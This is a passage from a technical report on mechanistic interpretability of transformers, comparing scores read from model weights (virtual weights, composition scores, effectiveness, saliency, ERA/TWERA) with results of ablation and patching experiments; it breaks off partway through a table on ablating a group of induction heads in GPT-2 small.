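In six of the seven models, freezing the values had two to eight times the effect of freezing the gates. TinyLlama is the exception, but its two figures differ by only 0.010, less than the sampling error of a single AUC (about 0.022). Although a gate can give a weak input a large effect, the MLPs in most of these models weakened the truth signal mainly through the values, not through the gates as Vicidomini had originally expected. The experiment covers only one kind of information and measures how readable it is, not whether the model answers correctly.

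The result also depends on whether the gate is frozen at its average before or after its activation function. Vicidomini averaged after the activation function, and averaging before it reversed the sign of the result. For instance, if the input to a ReLU gate is −3 on one sentence and 1 on the other, the average input is −1, which gives a gate factor of 0. The separate gate factors are 0 and 1, which average to 0.5.

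Vicidomini couldn't apply this split to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Tokens from the two sentences of a pair may go to different experts, so there is no common set of gates to compare. A router is also a more drastic gate than those inside neurons, because a small change in its input can switch which weights process the token. Two such models from IBM's Granite family had unusual MLP results but typical attention results. Vicidomini suspects that routing caused this but didn't test it.

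In another intervention, Vicidomini tested alignment with the truth direction by removing the part of an MLP's output at right angles to it. This lowered the AUC at a later layer by 0.021 to 0.033 in three of six models, and made little difference or slightly raised it in the other three. The removed part can't move the stream along the truth direction where the MLP writes it, so its influence must come from later blocks that read it and write something else. But it makes up nearly the whole output vector, so removing it is a much larger intervention than removing a single direction.

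### Redirecting attention

If s_j is a head's attention weight on position j and v_j is the value there, the head's output is

o = Σ s_j v_j.

A small change in the stream can alter this output in two ways:

do = Σ s_j dv_j + Σ v_j ds_j.

The first term keeps the attention pattern fixed and changes what the head copies, while the second keeps the values fixed and changes where the head copies from. Jaca and colleagues make the same division and point out that the first term can't amplify a change by more than the norm of the OV matrix. The input-dependent amplification comes from the second term.

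If only the score of position j changes, by dz, the output changes by

do = s_j × (v_j − o) × dz.

As with a gate, the effect of changing the attention score at position j depends on something the component that caused the change didn't supply, in this case the difference between the value at j and the head's current output. The change in score is also a product of the query and the change in the key, so a write that alters a key affects the score only to the extent that the query matches the alteration. A composition score for keys includes neither the current query nor the values.

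For example, suppose a head attends to two positions, and a component raises the first position's score by 2 without changing either value.

| Values | Scores before | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and −10 | Equal | 0 | 7.62 | 7.62 |
| 10 and 10 | Equal | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 and −10 | First ahead by 8 | 9.993 | 9.999 | 0.006 |

A component's effect through an attention score can vary even when its connection to the score stays the same. The effect is large when the head divides its attention between two positions that hold different values, and negligible when the head already attends almost entirely to one position.

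Jaca and colleagues checked how often attention is divided in this way by computing the entropy of each head's attention pattern, which is 0 if all the attention goes to one position and highest if it is spread evenly. In the DeepSeek model, entropy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent of its maximum across all heads and layers, so attention could generally be redirected. But this doesn't show how much of any component's effect comes from redirecting attention.

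Jaca and colleagues also estimated the largest factor by which each attention block can amplify a small change to the whole sequence. This factor exceeded 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

### Rescaling the residual stream

In RMSNorm, the version of normalisation in Llama and Qwen models, the scale S that divides the stream vector x is the length of x divided by the square root of its number of entries. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, first subtracts the mean of the entries. As Jaca and colleagues show, a small change dx alters the output of RMSNorm by

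(1/S) × [dx − x × (x · dx) / ‖x‖²].

The first term in the brackets is the change itself. The second rescales everything else in the stream, because a longer stream means a larger S. If dx points in the same direction as x, the two terms cancel and the normalised vector doesn't change. So a write can line up perfectly with what a block reads and still have no effect on that block, if the stream already points that way.

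A neuron can also change the output when its virtual weight to every logit is zero. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 3, and a neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. The stream's length rises from 3 to 5, so the final normalisation shrinks all other contributions to three fifths of their previous size. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, with logits of 5 and 0, the logits become 3 and 0, and the first token's probability falls from 99.3 to 95.3 per cent.

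Gradient estimates of this effect depend on whether the neuron starts out active. When it is active, the gradient predicts that removing it will raise the first logit by 1.92, close to the true increase of 2. When it is inactive, the gradient is zero, because a very small write at right angles to the stream barely changes the stream's length.

This kind of rescaling happens before every block, so each component can influence almost every component after it. Gemma-2 models also normalise each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. This lets one neuron change the size of the other neurons' contributions in its own layer, so Vicidomini's split for Gemma needs a third term for the scale.

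In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) calculated each attention head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit in GPT-2 small in two ways, with the final rescaling factor S fixed and with S recomputed after removing the head's output. Fixing S caused an average error of 49 per cent of the typical contribution (95 per cent confidence interval, 30 to 66 per cent). Some of this error may not affect predictions, because the measure uses raw logits. Rescaling also changes any offset shared by all the logits, and softmax ignores that change.

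### Entropy neurons

The best-studied components that act through normalisation are entropy neurons. Earlier researchers noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer with unusually long write vectors and almost no connection to the logits. Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons in 2024, because raising their activation changed the entropy of the model's predictions more than raising the activation of other neurons did. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

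*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) investigates how the neurons work. Two measures of their weights gave conflicting evidence about whether they mattered. Their norms were high, which weight decay penalises, so the neurons presumably did something useful. But the cosines between each neuron's write vector and the unembedding vectors of all the tokens varied very little, so each neuron added nearly the same amount to every logit, which has almost no effect on the probabilities.

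GPT-2 small has a 768-dimensional residual stream, but the singular values of its unembedding matrix drop to almost zero at about the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively along the last dozen or so singular directions, which the unembedding maps almost to zero.

To test whether normalisation carried the effect, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron by setting its activation to its mean over 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured two quantities:

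- The total effect is the average absolute change in loss when the final normalisation recomputes its scale.
- The direct effect is the same average when the scale keeps its value from the original run.

The fraction 1 − (direct effect / total effect) then estimates how much of the neuron's influence depends on the scale. The total and direct effects differed substantially for six entropy neurons, but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. In some cases, an entropy neuron's direct effect was only a small fraction of the total, so an analysis that fixes the scale would have missed most of the neuron's influence.

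Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, including a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Ablating them changed the model's confidence but seldom its top prediction. In GPT-2 small and Llama 2, the neurons that wrote most to directions with little direct effect on the logits also tended to depend most on normalisation for their effect. A researcher who knows to look at these directions can therefore use weights to help locate entropy neurons, even though the neurons' connections to the logits make them appear to do nothing.

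In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-2 small a passage of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. The model's induction heads made its predictions very confident during the copy. The researchers then kept one entropy neuron in layer 11 from rising above its average activation over the first 100 tokens. The entropy of the predictions during the copy fell by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented large losses when it was confidently wrong.

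They also forced an induction head in layer 5 to attend only to the first token, and the neuron's activation dropped sharply. Doing the same to either of two other induction heads had little effect alone but lowered the activation further when combined with the first. The layer 5 head can therefore influence every logit through a neuron that has almost no direct connection to any of them. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up on this link by examining whether entropy neurons help regulate how much a model copies from its context.

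In Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues found a neuron that moves the model's predictions closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in text, although its weights suggest the opposite. Its write vector lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This counteracts the model's tendency, on average, to predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions that had undergone further training, which often changes a model's confidence. Each pair had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar norms and similar variance in their effects on the logits, so the paper concludes that these neurons can't account for the change in confidence. But the norms and variance are both computed from the weights, so they wouldn't show whether further training had made the same neurons more or less active.

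Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing normalisation from GPT-2. They replaced the varying scale with a constant in one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement so that it could adapt. The entropy neurons were inactive in the resulting models, as expected if they work only through the scale.

### When strong weights are a fair guide

The product rule also shows which comparisons between weights are safe. On any one input, the sources that feed a neuron's value share the factor φ(g), so multiplying each source's weight by its activation ranks them correctly. The sources that feed its gate share the factor φ′(g) × u, so the same method ranks them correctly for small changes. Comparing a gate source with a value source, or sources that feed different neurons, can mislead because the factors can differ.

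If a gate stays about equally open on all the inputs of interest, the path through the neuron's value is linear. The same is true of an attention head whose pattern doesn't change. In the number-comparison task, Hindupur and colleagues found that a single head in layer 14 copies the first number to the second number's position. The head attends to the first number whatever its value, so for this purpose its attention weight is almost constant, and the OV matrix should describe well what the head passes on.

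The two numbers then combine roughly by addition. When Hindupur and colleagues patched the two number directions separately, the model switched to the answer they were testing for in 68 per cent of cases where the first number had changed and 89 per cent where the second had. When they patched the plane containing both directions, the rates were 81 and 95 per cent. They describe the two results as nearly matching, which fits the second number, with a gap of 6 percentage points, better than the first, with a gap of 13. Comparing the two numbers still depends on gated neurons.

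Normalisation also matters less on average than its connections suggest. After extra training to work without it, GPT-2 models had a loss on filtered test text only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. Rescaling may still have mattered in the original models, because the extra training let them adapt. On unfiltered text, however, the largest model without normalisation had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. Removing normalisation didn't make attribution patching significantly more accurate, which suggests that most of the method's error comes from other nonlinearities.

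Evidence also suggests that whole networks respond almost linearly to small changes. Jaca and colleagues disturbed the embedding of a single token by different amounts and measured the resulting change in later layers. In the middle of the network, the change grew as the initial disturbance raised to the power of 0.993 ± 0.007, where a power of 1 would be exactly linear. They also estimated how much each MLP layer amplifies a small random change, on average, from the overall norms of its three weight matrices and two averages of its activations. The estimate followed the measured value in most layers but was less accurate in the second and third.

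In that estimate, the weights are useful only in combination with activations. The nearly linear response likewise holds only around a particular input. On another input, different gates are open and heads attend to different positions, so the slopes differ. Ablation and patching usually change activations by much more than these small disturbances, enough to close a gate or change where a head attends.

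## Large weights that do nothing or do harm

Some strong connections have no effect on a model's predictions, and others make them worse. A weak connection can also have a large effect. Researchers use the term "interference weights" for virtual weights that do nothing useful or do harm. They arise because many connections have to share a narrow residual stream.

### Why a narrow stream produces unwanted connections

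A network can represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition. It works because most features are inactive on most inputs, so overlapping features rarely interfere with each other.

Suppose a network has to send five features through a two-dimensional stream and recover each one. It needs only five connections, one from each feature to itself. If the features' directions are evenly spaced around a circle and all the vectors have length 1, the virtual weights are the cosines of the angles between the directions.

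| Angle between source and target | Number of connections | Virtual weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5 | 1 |
| 72° | 10 | 0.31 |
| 144° | 10 | −0.81 |

Twenty of the 25 connections serve no purpose, and ten of those are almost as strong as the useful ones.

Suppose a separate ReLU neuron with an offset of −0.31 reads each feature. When only the first feature is active, with an activation of 1, its neuron outputs 0.69 and the other four output 0. When the first and third features are both active, their neurons each receive 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12 and output 0, so the network loses both features. The second feature is inactive, but its direction lies between the other two, so its neuron receives 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31 and outputs 0.31 as if the feature were present.

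The connections between two layers overlap in the same way, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) called weight superposition. Suppose a computation needs a certain ideal weight from feature i in one layer to feature j in the next. Because the network stores all such weights in one smaller matrix, this one also changes the virtual weight from any other feature k to any other feature l, by

ideal weight × (cosine between i and k) × (cosine between j and l).

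An ideal weight of 3 with cosines of 0.5 and 0.6 adds 0.9 to the connection from k to l, even if k and l are unrelated. The overlap can also be useful, for instance if both connections should be positive.

With enough connections, some unwanted ones will be large. As a rough guide, if the virtual weights from one token to a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens were random and normally distributed around zero, the largest would typically be about 3.5 standard deviations above zero. A useful connection two standard deviations above zero would rank below about 90 random ones.

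### A toy model of interference

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which connections are useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, avoided this problem with a small network whose task is to reproduce its input. It compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and expands them again:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW, a 100 × 100 matrix. Each feature should connect only to itself, so only 100 of the 10,000 entries are useful.

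Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference. Under the first, each observed weight is the sum of an ideal weight and an interference term. Under the second, a virtual weight is real if removing it alone raises the loss, and interference otherwise. The definitions can disagree. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.7, the interference term is −0.3 under the first definition, but the weight may still count as real under the second.

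They then trained the same network again from a different random starting point. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the interference weights became more structured but still didn't match across networks. Agreement between separate training runs is therefore some evidence that a connection is useful.

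If interference weights were always small, researchers could ignore every weight below a threshold. To test a harder case, Olah and colleagues built a second toy model that compresses 128 features into 16 dimensions and has to compute a random set of connections between them. In this model, useful and interference weights overlapped strongly in size, so no threshold could separate them. The researchers had to search for this setup, and they found no version that kept all the properties they wanted once training had converged. They describe all their results as preliminary.

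### Effectiveness and helpfulness

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson look for interference in the trained one-layer transformer described earlier, whose 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights. They score each virtual weight by its effectiveness (how much it changes the model's predictions) and a sample of them by helpfulness (whether the change improves the predictions).

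Effectiveness estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a).

Here, a is the list of amounts the weight adds to each token's logit, and Var_p(a) is their variance, with each vocabulary token counted in proportion to its predicted probability p. If the weight adds the same amount to every logit, the variance is zero, which is correct because such a change doesn't affect the softmax output. The average is over about 537 million tokens of training text.

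For a weight w from a source with activation s straight to the logit of token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j).

Suppose a source with an activation of 1 has a weight of 5 to a token with probability one in a million, and a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.1. On that input, the first weight has a score of 0.0000125 and the second has a score of 0.045. The smaller weight is 3,600 times as effective because no plausible boost would make the first token likely.

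Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. For the same kind of connection, removing the weight multiplies token j's term in the softmax by e^(−sw). On a single input, the loss therefore changes by

log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if j is the correct token.

Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token whose predicted probability is 0.3. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.21 when the token is wrong and raises it by 0.79 when the token is correct. If the token is correct a fraction f of the time, removal changes the loss by f − 0.21 on average, so the weight helps if the token is correct more than 21 per cent of the time. A positive weight to a token that is never correct raises the loss, however small its effect.

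Measuring helpfulness takes much more computation than measuring effectiveness. A weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it can take a great deal of text to establish even the sign of its average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens for each estimate in their random samples. Effectiveness takes less computation because the average in the formula for logits doesn't contain w. A single pass over the text collects the averages for all pairs of sources and targets.

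### What the largest weights do

The connection from "IN" to "utions" has both problems. It is the largest direct weight from "IN", but "utions" never follows "IN". The model still correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in a word such as ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in the capitalised titles of academic papers.

The model predicts "E" because three paths through it all raise that token somewhat. Reading only the strongest connection on each path would give three wrong predictions, because the direct path from the current token and its position gives its largest boost to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION".

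The "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and the little effect it has is harmful. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top of the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top tokens were also capitalised continuations.

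Effectiveness also separates these weights more clearly than size does. The median weight from "IN" is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is a ten-thousandth of the maximum.

Large weights aren't always misleading. The Chinese-text feature has its largest weights to East Asian punctuation and parts of Chinese characters. These weights are also helpful, and sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list. By contrast, a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down the list, but some of the most harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

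The newline feature's largest positive weights, which come from positions in the text, explain almost nothing about when the feature is active. The most effective and helpful weights are those from the newline token and the negative ones from whitespace tokens such as spaces.

Attention gives the feature similar input at newlines and at other whitespace in code. Suppose this input is 3 and the feature becomes active above 2. If the direct weight is 0.2 from a newline and −4 from a space, the totals are 3.2 and −1, so only the newline activates the feature. The newline's weight is small because the input from attention is already above the threshold. The feature distinguishes the two mainly because the space inhibits it.

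A score based on slopes would miss this inhibition, because the slope is zero while the feature is inactive. Turner and colleagues instead recompute the feature's activation with the weight removed. In the example, removing the space's weight raises the total from −1 to 3 and switches the feature on, so the weight's measured effect is large.

The same study checks the connections that determine where heads attend. As with activations, redirecting attention between positions with identical downstream effects changes nothing, so a weight that only does this has an effectiveness score of zero, regardless of its size.

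### How many virtual weights matter

Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights across the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one, while size did not separate helpful weights from harmful ones as consistently.

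They then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for scoring. The intact model's loss was about 3.38 nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.070 in loss lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 7 per cent. Removing the smallest weights first did far worse at every level for every type of connection except negative weights from features to logits.

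Even with 85 per cent of its weights removed, the expanded model has about 50 million left, 17 times the original model's parameter count. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1 per cent of the weights, roughly the size of the original model, performance dropped sharply.

A better score might not help much, because many of the remaining weights appear to be useful. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness and 12.7 per cent had no effect. The 47.6 per cent is weak evidence, since a weight with no benefit would still have about an even chance of a positive estimate. But when Turner and colleagues counted only weights whose confidence interval excluded zero, the helpful share was still in the tens of per cent.

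Most of these benefits are tiny. Keeping the most helpful 2.43 per cent of all virtual weights would preserve 90 per cent of the total measured benefit, and keeping 13.6 per cent would preserve 99 per cent. In the sample, the total benefit was about 13 times the total harm. These sums treat each weight separately, but removing many at once may have a different effect.

It is unclear how far the figures apply to other models, because this one has only one layer and no normalisation. It was also still improving when training stopped, and interference changed with further training in the toy model.

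The figures also depend on the choice of components. Some of the transcoder features respond to several unrelated things, and the four attention heads probably do too. Turner and colleagues suspect that changing the set of components would simplify the model more than improving the score would. But the "utions" example doesn't depend on learned features, because it is a direct connection between two vocabulary tokens.

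### From magnitude to saliency

Engineers who prune neural networks faced a similar problem long before anyone studied virtual weights. Pruning makes a network smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed removing the weights with the lowest saliency instead. They defined saliency as the change in training error caused by deleting a weight, and estimated it as

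saliency = ½ × curvature × weight².

The curvature is the second derivative of the error with respect to the weight. A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.02. A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 4 has a saliency of 0.5, so deleting the smaller weight should do 25 times as much damage.

The estimate assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the slope of the error is zero, and that the error is roughly quadratic around it. It also assumes that the effects of deleting several weights add up. In a handwritten-digit recognition network with 2,578 parameters, the predictions were good for about the first 800 deletions. After retraining, the network performed almost as well with 1,500 parameters removed.

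Deleting weights by saliency increased the error much less than deleting them by magnitude. Deleting them at random increased it so much more than either method that Le Cun and colleagues couldn't plot the result on the same scale, so magnitude was still a far better guide than chance in that network.

*Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon as a successor to Optimal Brain Damage, states that magnitude pruning often removes the wrong weights because small weights can be necessary for low error. It also rejects the assumption that deleting several weights together changes the error by the sum of their separate effects. This assumption fails when weights are redundant.

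Effectiveness is closely related to saliency. For a virtual weight that feeds a logit, the average of s² p_j (1 − p_j) is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, so the two formulas are the same. But Optimal Brain Damage can't detect harmful weights, because deleting any weight at a minimum of the loss should increase the loss or leave it unchanged.

Virtual weights can be harmful even at a minimum of the loss. Training can bring the slope of the loss for each parameter to zero, but no parameter controls only one virtual weight. Reducing the weight from "IN" to "utions" would mean changing vectors that many other connections use. For the same reason, no edit to the original parameters would remove just one virtual weight, so Turner and colleagues could remove individual weights only from the expanded model.

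### Multiplying weights by activation

Computing curvature for a large language model is expensive. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, use a simpler score called Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the overall size of the activations it receives:

score = |weight| × √(sum of squared activations).

Sums over a small amount of text are enough. This matters in large language models because a few entries of their activation vectors can be about 100 times as large as the rest. A small weight that multiplies one of these entries may contribute more than a large weight that multiplies an ordinary one, as with sources A and B at the start of this report.

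Sun, Liu and colleagues removed half the weights in the linear layers of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, without retraining it. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for which lower is better. The intact model's perplexity was 5.68. The pruned model's perplexity depended on how they scored weights for removal and which weights they compared with each other.

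| Weights compared | Magnitude only | Magnitude × activation |
|---|---|---|
| All weights in a layer | 17.29 | 7.95 |
| Weights into the same output | 13.41 | 7.26 |
| Weights from the same input | 8.86 | 8.86 |

In the last row, all the weights in each comparison receive the same activation, so the two scores must rank them the same way. Magnitude pruning also does much less damage there than in the other rows. This suggests that magnitude fails largely because it compares weights whose sources are not equally active.

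The gap was smaller in a larger model from the same family. For LLaMA-65B, perplexity rose from 3.56 to 5.90 with magnitude pruning within each layer and to 4.57 with Wanda. Wanda measures only how much a weight matters to the output of its own layer. If a later component doesn't use that output, the weight can have a high score and no effect on the prediction.

### Weighting connections by coactivation

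When researchers trace circuits between learned features, they can correct virtual weights for how often the two features are active together. This is called coactivation. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Anthropic's researchers adopted from the transcoder work of Dunefsky and colleagues, is

ERA = V × average of (source activation, counted only when the target is active),

where V is the virtual weight. It gives the average contribution along the direct path through the residual stream. Inputs on which the target is inactive count as zero.

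Weakly active features are often hard to interpret, so Anthropic's researchers also introduced a version that gives more weight to inputs on which the target is strongly active. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is

TWERA = V × average of (source × target) / average of target.

For example, suppose a target feature has an activation of 8 on 10 per cent of tokens, 2 on another 10 per cent and 0 on the rest. Four sources connect to it, each active on a different 10 per cent of tokens.

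| Source | V | Source activation | Target activation at the same time | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| R | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| T | −10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores discard source P, whose weight is eight times that of Q or R, because P is never active at the same time as the target. ERA ranks Q and R equally, while TWERA ranks Q higher because the target is more active when Q is active than when R is.

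Both scores also discard source T, which could be a mistake. If the target would be active without T, the large negative weight is important because it keeps the target off. The same problem would affect the inhibitory weights of the newline feature, since they matter most where that feature is inactive. Unlike effectiveness, neither score involves recomputing what would happen without the weight.

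Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness was usually close to a version of expected attribution, although effectiveness also accounts for whether a contribution reaches the model's predictions. They regard the change of score as a modest improvement, and note that effectiveness and helpfulness don't scale well to large models, where approximations such as ERA and TWERA may remain useful.

Olah and colleagues tested similar approximations on their toy model. They compared weight size, expected attribution, target-weighted attribution and how often a weight had any effect, treating the change in loss as the correct answer. The approximations looked much better when judged by how much of the total benefit they captured than by how many useful weights they found.

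All these corrections lose one of the main advantages of reading weights, which is that weights are the same for every input. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that TWERA can differ greatly from the original virtual weights and depends on the dataset used to measure coactivation. A weight of 0.1 can outrank a weight of 10 if the features it connects are active together often enough, and another dataset could reverse the order.

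A connection that looks like interference on one dataset may matter on unusual inputs. In the five-feature example, the unwanted connections had no effect unless two particular features were active together. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think it likely that researchers studying a model's alignment can mostly ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

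## Weight scores tested against interventions

Several studies compute a score from a network's weights and then check it by running the network, usually with an intervention. The agreement ranges from close to almost none, and it depends a lot on how far the measured effect is from the weights used in the score.

### Which inputs drive a neuron

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked how many earlier components a single MLP neuron depends on. They scored every earlier neuron, and every entry of the vector that an attention block passes to its output matrix, by

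score = (virtual weight)² × variance of the source's activation,

where they first divide the activation by the target's normalisation factor. The result is the variance of the source's contribution to the target's pre-activation. A source with a weight of 2 and a variance of 1 scores 4, while one with a weight of 0.5 and a variance of 100 scores 25. A source whose activation never changes scores 0 however large its weight, because it can't explain why the target is active on one token and inactive on another.

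For each target neuron, the researchers kept the inputs with the highest scores and replaced the rest with their averages. They always kept the token embedding and held the normalisation factor at its original value. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B. When they kept only the top-scoring 5 per cent of inputs, the altered pre-activation still distinguished tokens on which the neuron was clearly active from other tokens, with an AUC above 0.9 in most layers. Keeping a random 25 per cent gave an AUC of about 0.70 to 0.86 in the middle layers.

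Knittel and Pfister also ranked the inputs by each half of the score alone. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, large and XL, weights alone did nearly as well as the full score. In GPT-2 medium and Qwen, adding the variance visibly helped, especially when they kept few inputs. Variance alone did much worse in all five models. Knittel and Pfister suggest that weights alone are a poorer guide in GPT-2 medium and Qwen because the sources in those models differ more in how much their activations vary.

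This test favours weights. With normalisation fixed, a pre-activation is exactly the sum of each input's activation times its virtual weight, so the weights leave out only the inputs' activations. The signal also passes through no gate, softmax or later layer before it is measured. In Qwen, whose neurons are gated, the test covers only the gate reading. The test shows that the chosen inputs are sufficient to reproduce the neuron's behaviour, but not that they are necessary.

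In a harder test, Knittel and Pfister restricted every neuron in every layer at once, so that errors could spread. Masking the lowest-scoring quarter of the inputs hardly changed perplexity, while masking a random quarter noticeably raised it. As they kept fewer inputs, the full score no longer did better than variance alone. This change came when they kept between 10 and 5 per cent of inputs in GPT-2 small and medium, around 15 per cent in the two larger GPT-2 models, and between 25 and 15 per cent in Qwen. They didn't test the ranking by weights alone in this way, so it is unknown how well that ranking works when errors can spread.

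### Which tokens activate a feature

*Circuit Insights* uses weights to describe what activates a transcoder feature. For each feature, the method finds the tokens and earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to that feature. It then runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. At least one description passed this check for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B.

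Weights give uneven evidence about feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which activates on the word "all". Two of its strongest weights come from features in layers 16 and 18, and both connections also appear in a circuit computed for the prompt "The team completed all". But the tokens with the largest direct weights to the feature are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activates it.

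In the circuit for that prompt, the embedding of "all" contributes 8.91 to the layer 20 feature and the layer 18 feature contributes 8.03. The layer 18 feature detects "all" much more directly. Its largest token weights are to "All", "all" and "ALL", and the embedding of "all" contributes 60.67 to it. The mismatch probably arises because "Penh" doesn't activate the layer 18 feature, so the layer 20 feature lacks one of its two main inputs. The direct token weights alone don't show this dependence.

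Running a token alone may also rule out real connections. A layer 3 feature responds to code that uses the plotting library matplotlib, and it has a strong weight from a feature that detects words such as "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates the layer 3 feature on its own. The connection may matter only when the surrounding text is code, and this check removes the surrounding text.

*Circuit Insights* provides weaker evidence than an ablation study. The single-token test measures activation without changing any component, and the prompt-based circuit treats attention patterns and other nonlinearities as constants. The agreement on "all" is therefore mainly between two calculations that use the same weights, one of which also uses activations from a single prompt.

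### Single channels between attention heads

The composition scores of heads known to work together in GPT-2 small stood out only after Merullo and colleagues (2024) split the matrices into singular components, or channels. They also tested whether those channels mattered.

The researchers set the singular value of one channel to zero, rebuilt the head's matrices and ran the edited model on name-completion prompts. They measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the top-scoring channel from one inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7 to 14 per cent. The exception was head 3 in layer 7, where removing the one dominant channel had little effect. Four inhibition heads influence the same mover head, so the other three may have limited the damage from each edit.

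Merullo and colleagues also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of one channel's output direction. The correct name came first in half of their 200 prompts and second in the other half. For one channel in layer 8, scaling the vector down made the mover avoid whichever name came first, and scaling it up made the mover avoid the second. Random heads and other channels had no such effect. The researchers had located the right channel from the weights, but they needed an intervention to discover that it carried the position of a name.

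These results favour weights, but the researchers already knew which heads interacted. They were choosing among 64 channels of a head in a known circuit, which is much easier than finding the circuit.

### A map of every connection

Wang started without a known circuit and computed coupling coefficients, the generalised composition scores described earlier, for all eligible pairs of components in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs had coefficients at least two standard deviations from chance, averaged over connections to keys, queries and values.

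In GPT-2 small, most query connections scored above chance (61 per cent above, 27 per cent below), while most value connections scored below it (25 per cent above, 65 per cent below). Wang calls pairs below chance "avoidant" because the later head reads less of what the earlier head can write than it would if the two were oriented at random. Why so many value connections are avoidant is an open question.

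In training checkpoints from two Pythia models, 61 to 84 per cent of key and query connections were already above chance after 1,000 steps and none were below, while avoidance developed later. Randomly initialised models are at chance, so training must produce both patterns, but their existence doesn't show what they do.

Wang looked for groups of heads in GPT-2 small by linking pairs whose connection stood out from others of the same type and distance. A standard algorithm for finding densely linked groups then divided the linked heads into five groups of 19 to 38 heads. The division stayed mostly the same across ten runs with different random seeds.

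One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which Wang had separately identified by their attention patterns. For each of the five, the earlier head with the highest key score to it was the previous-token head, as expected from the known induction mechanism. The map therefore recovered that part of the circuit from weights.

### Ablating a community

Wang then tested whether the 30-head community carries out in-context copying. Each test prompt consisted of a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The tokens are unpredictable the first time, but a model that can copy predicts them easily the second time. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In the intact model it was 12.61 − 0.21 = 12.40 nats.

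Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages raised the loss on the second block to 11.76, almost as high as on the first, and removed 94.7 per cent of the gain. Wang also ablated parts of the community and compared each part with five random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Number | Gain lost | Median loss for matched random sets |
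|---|---|---|---|
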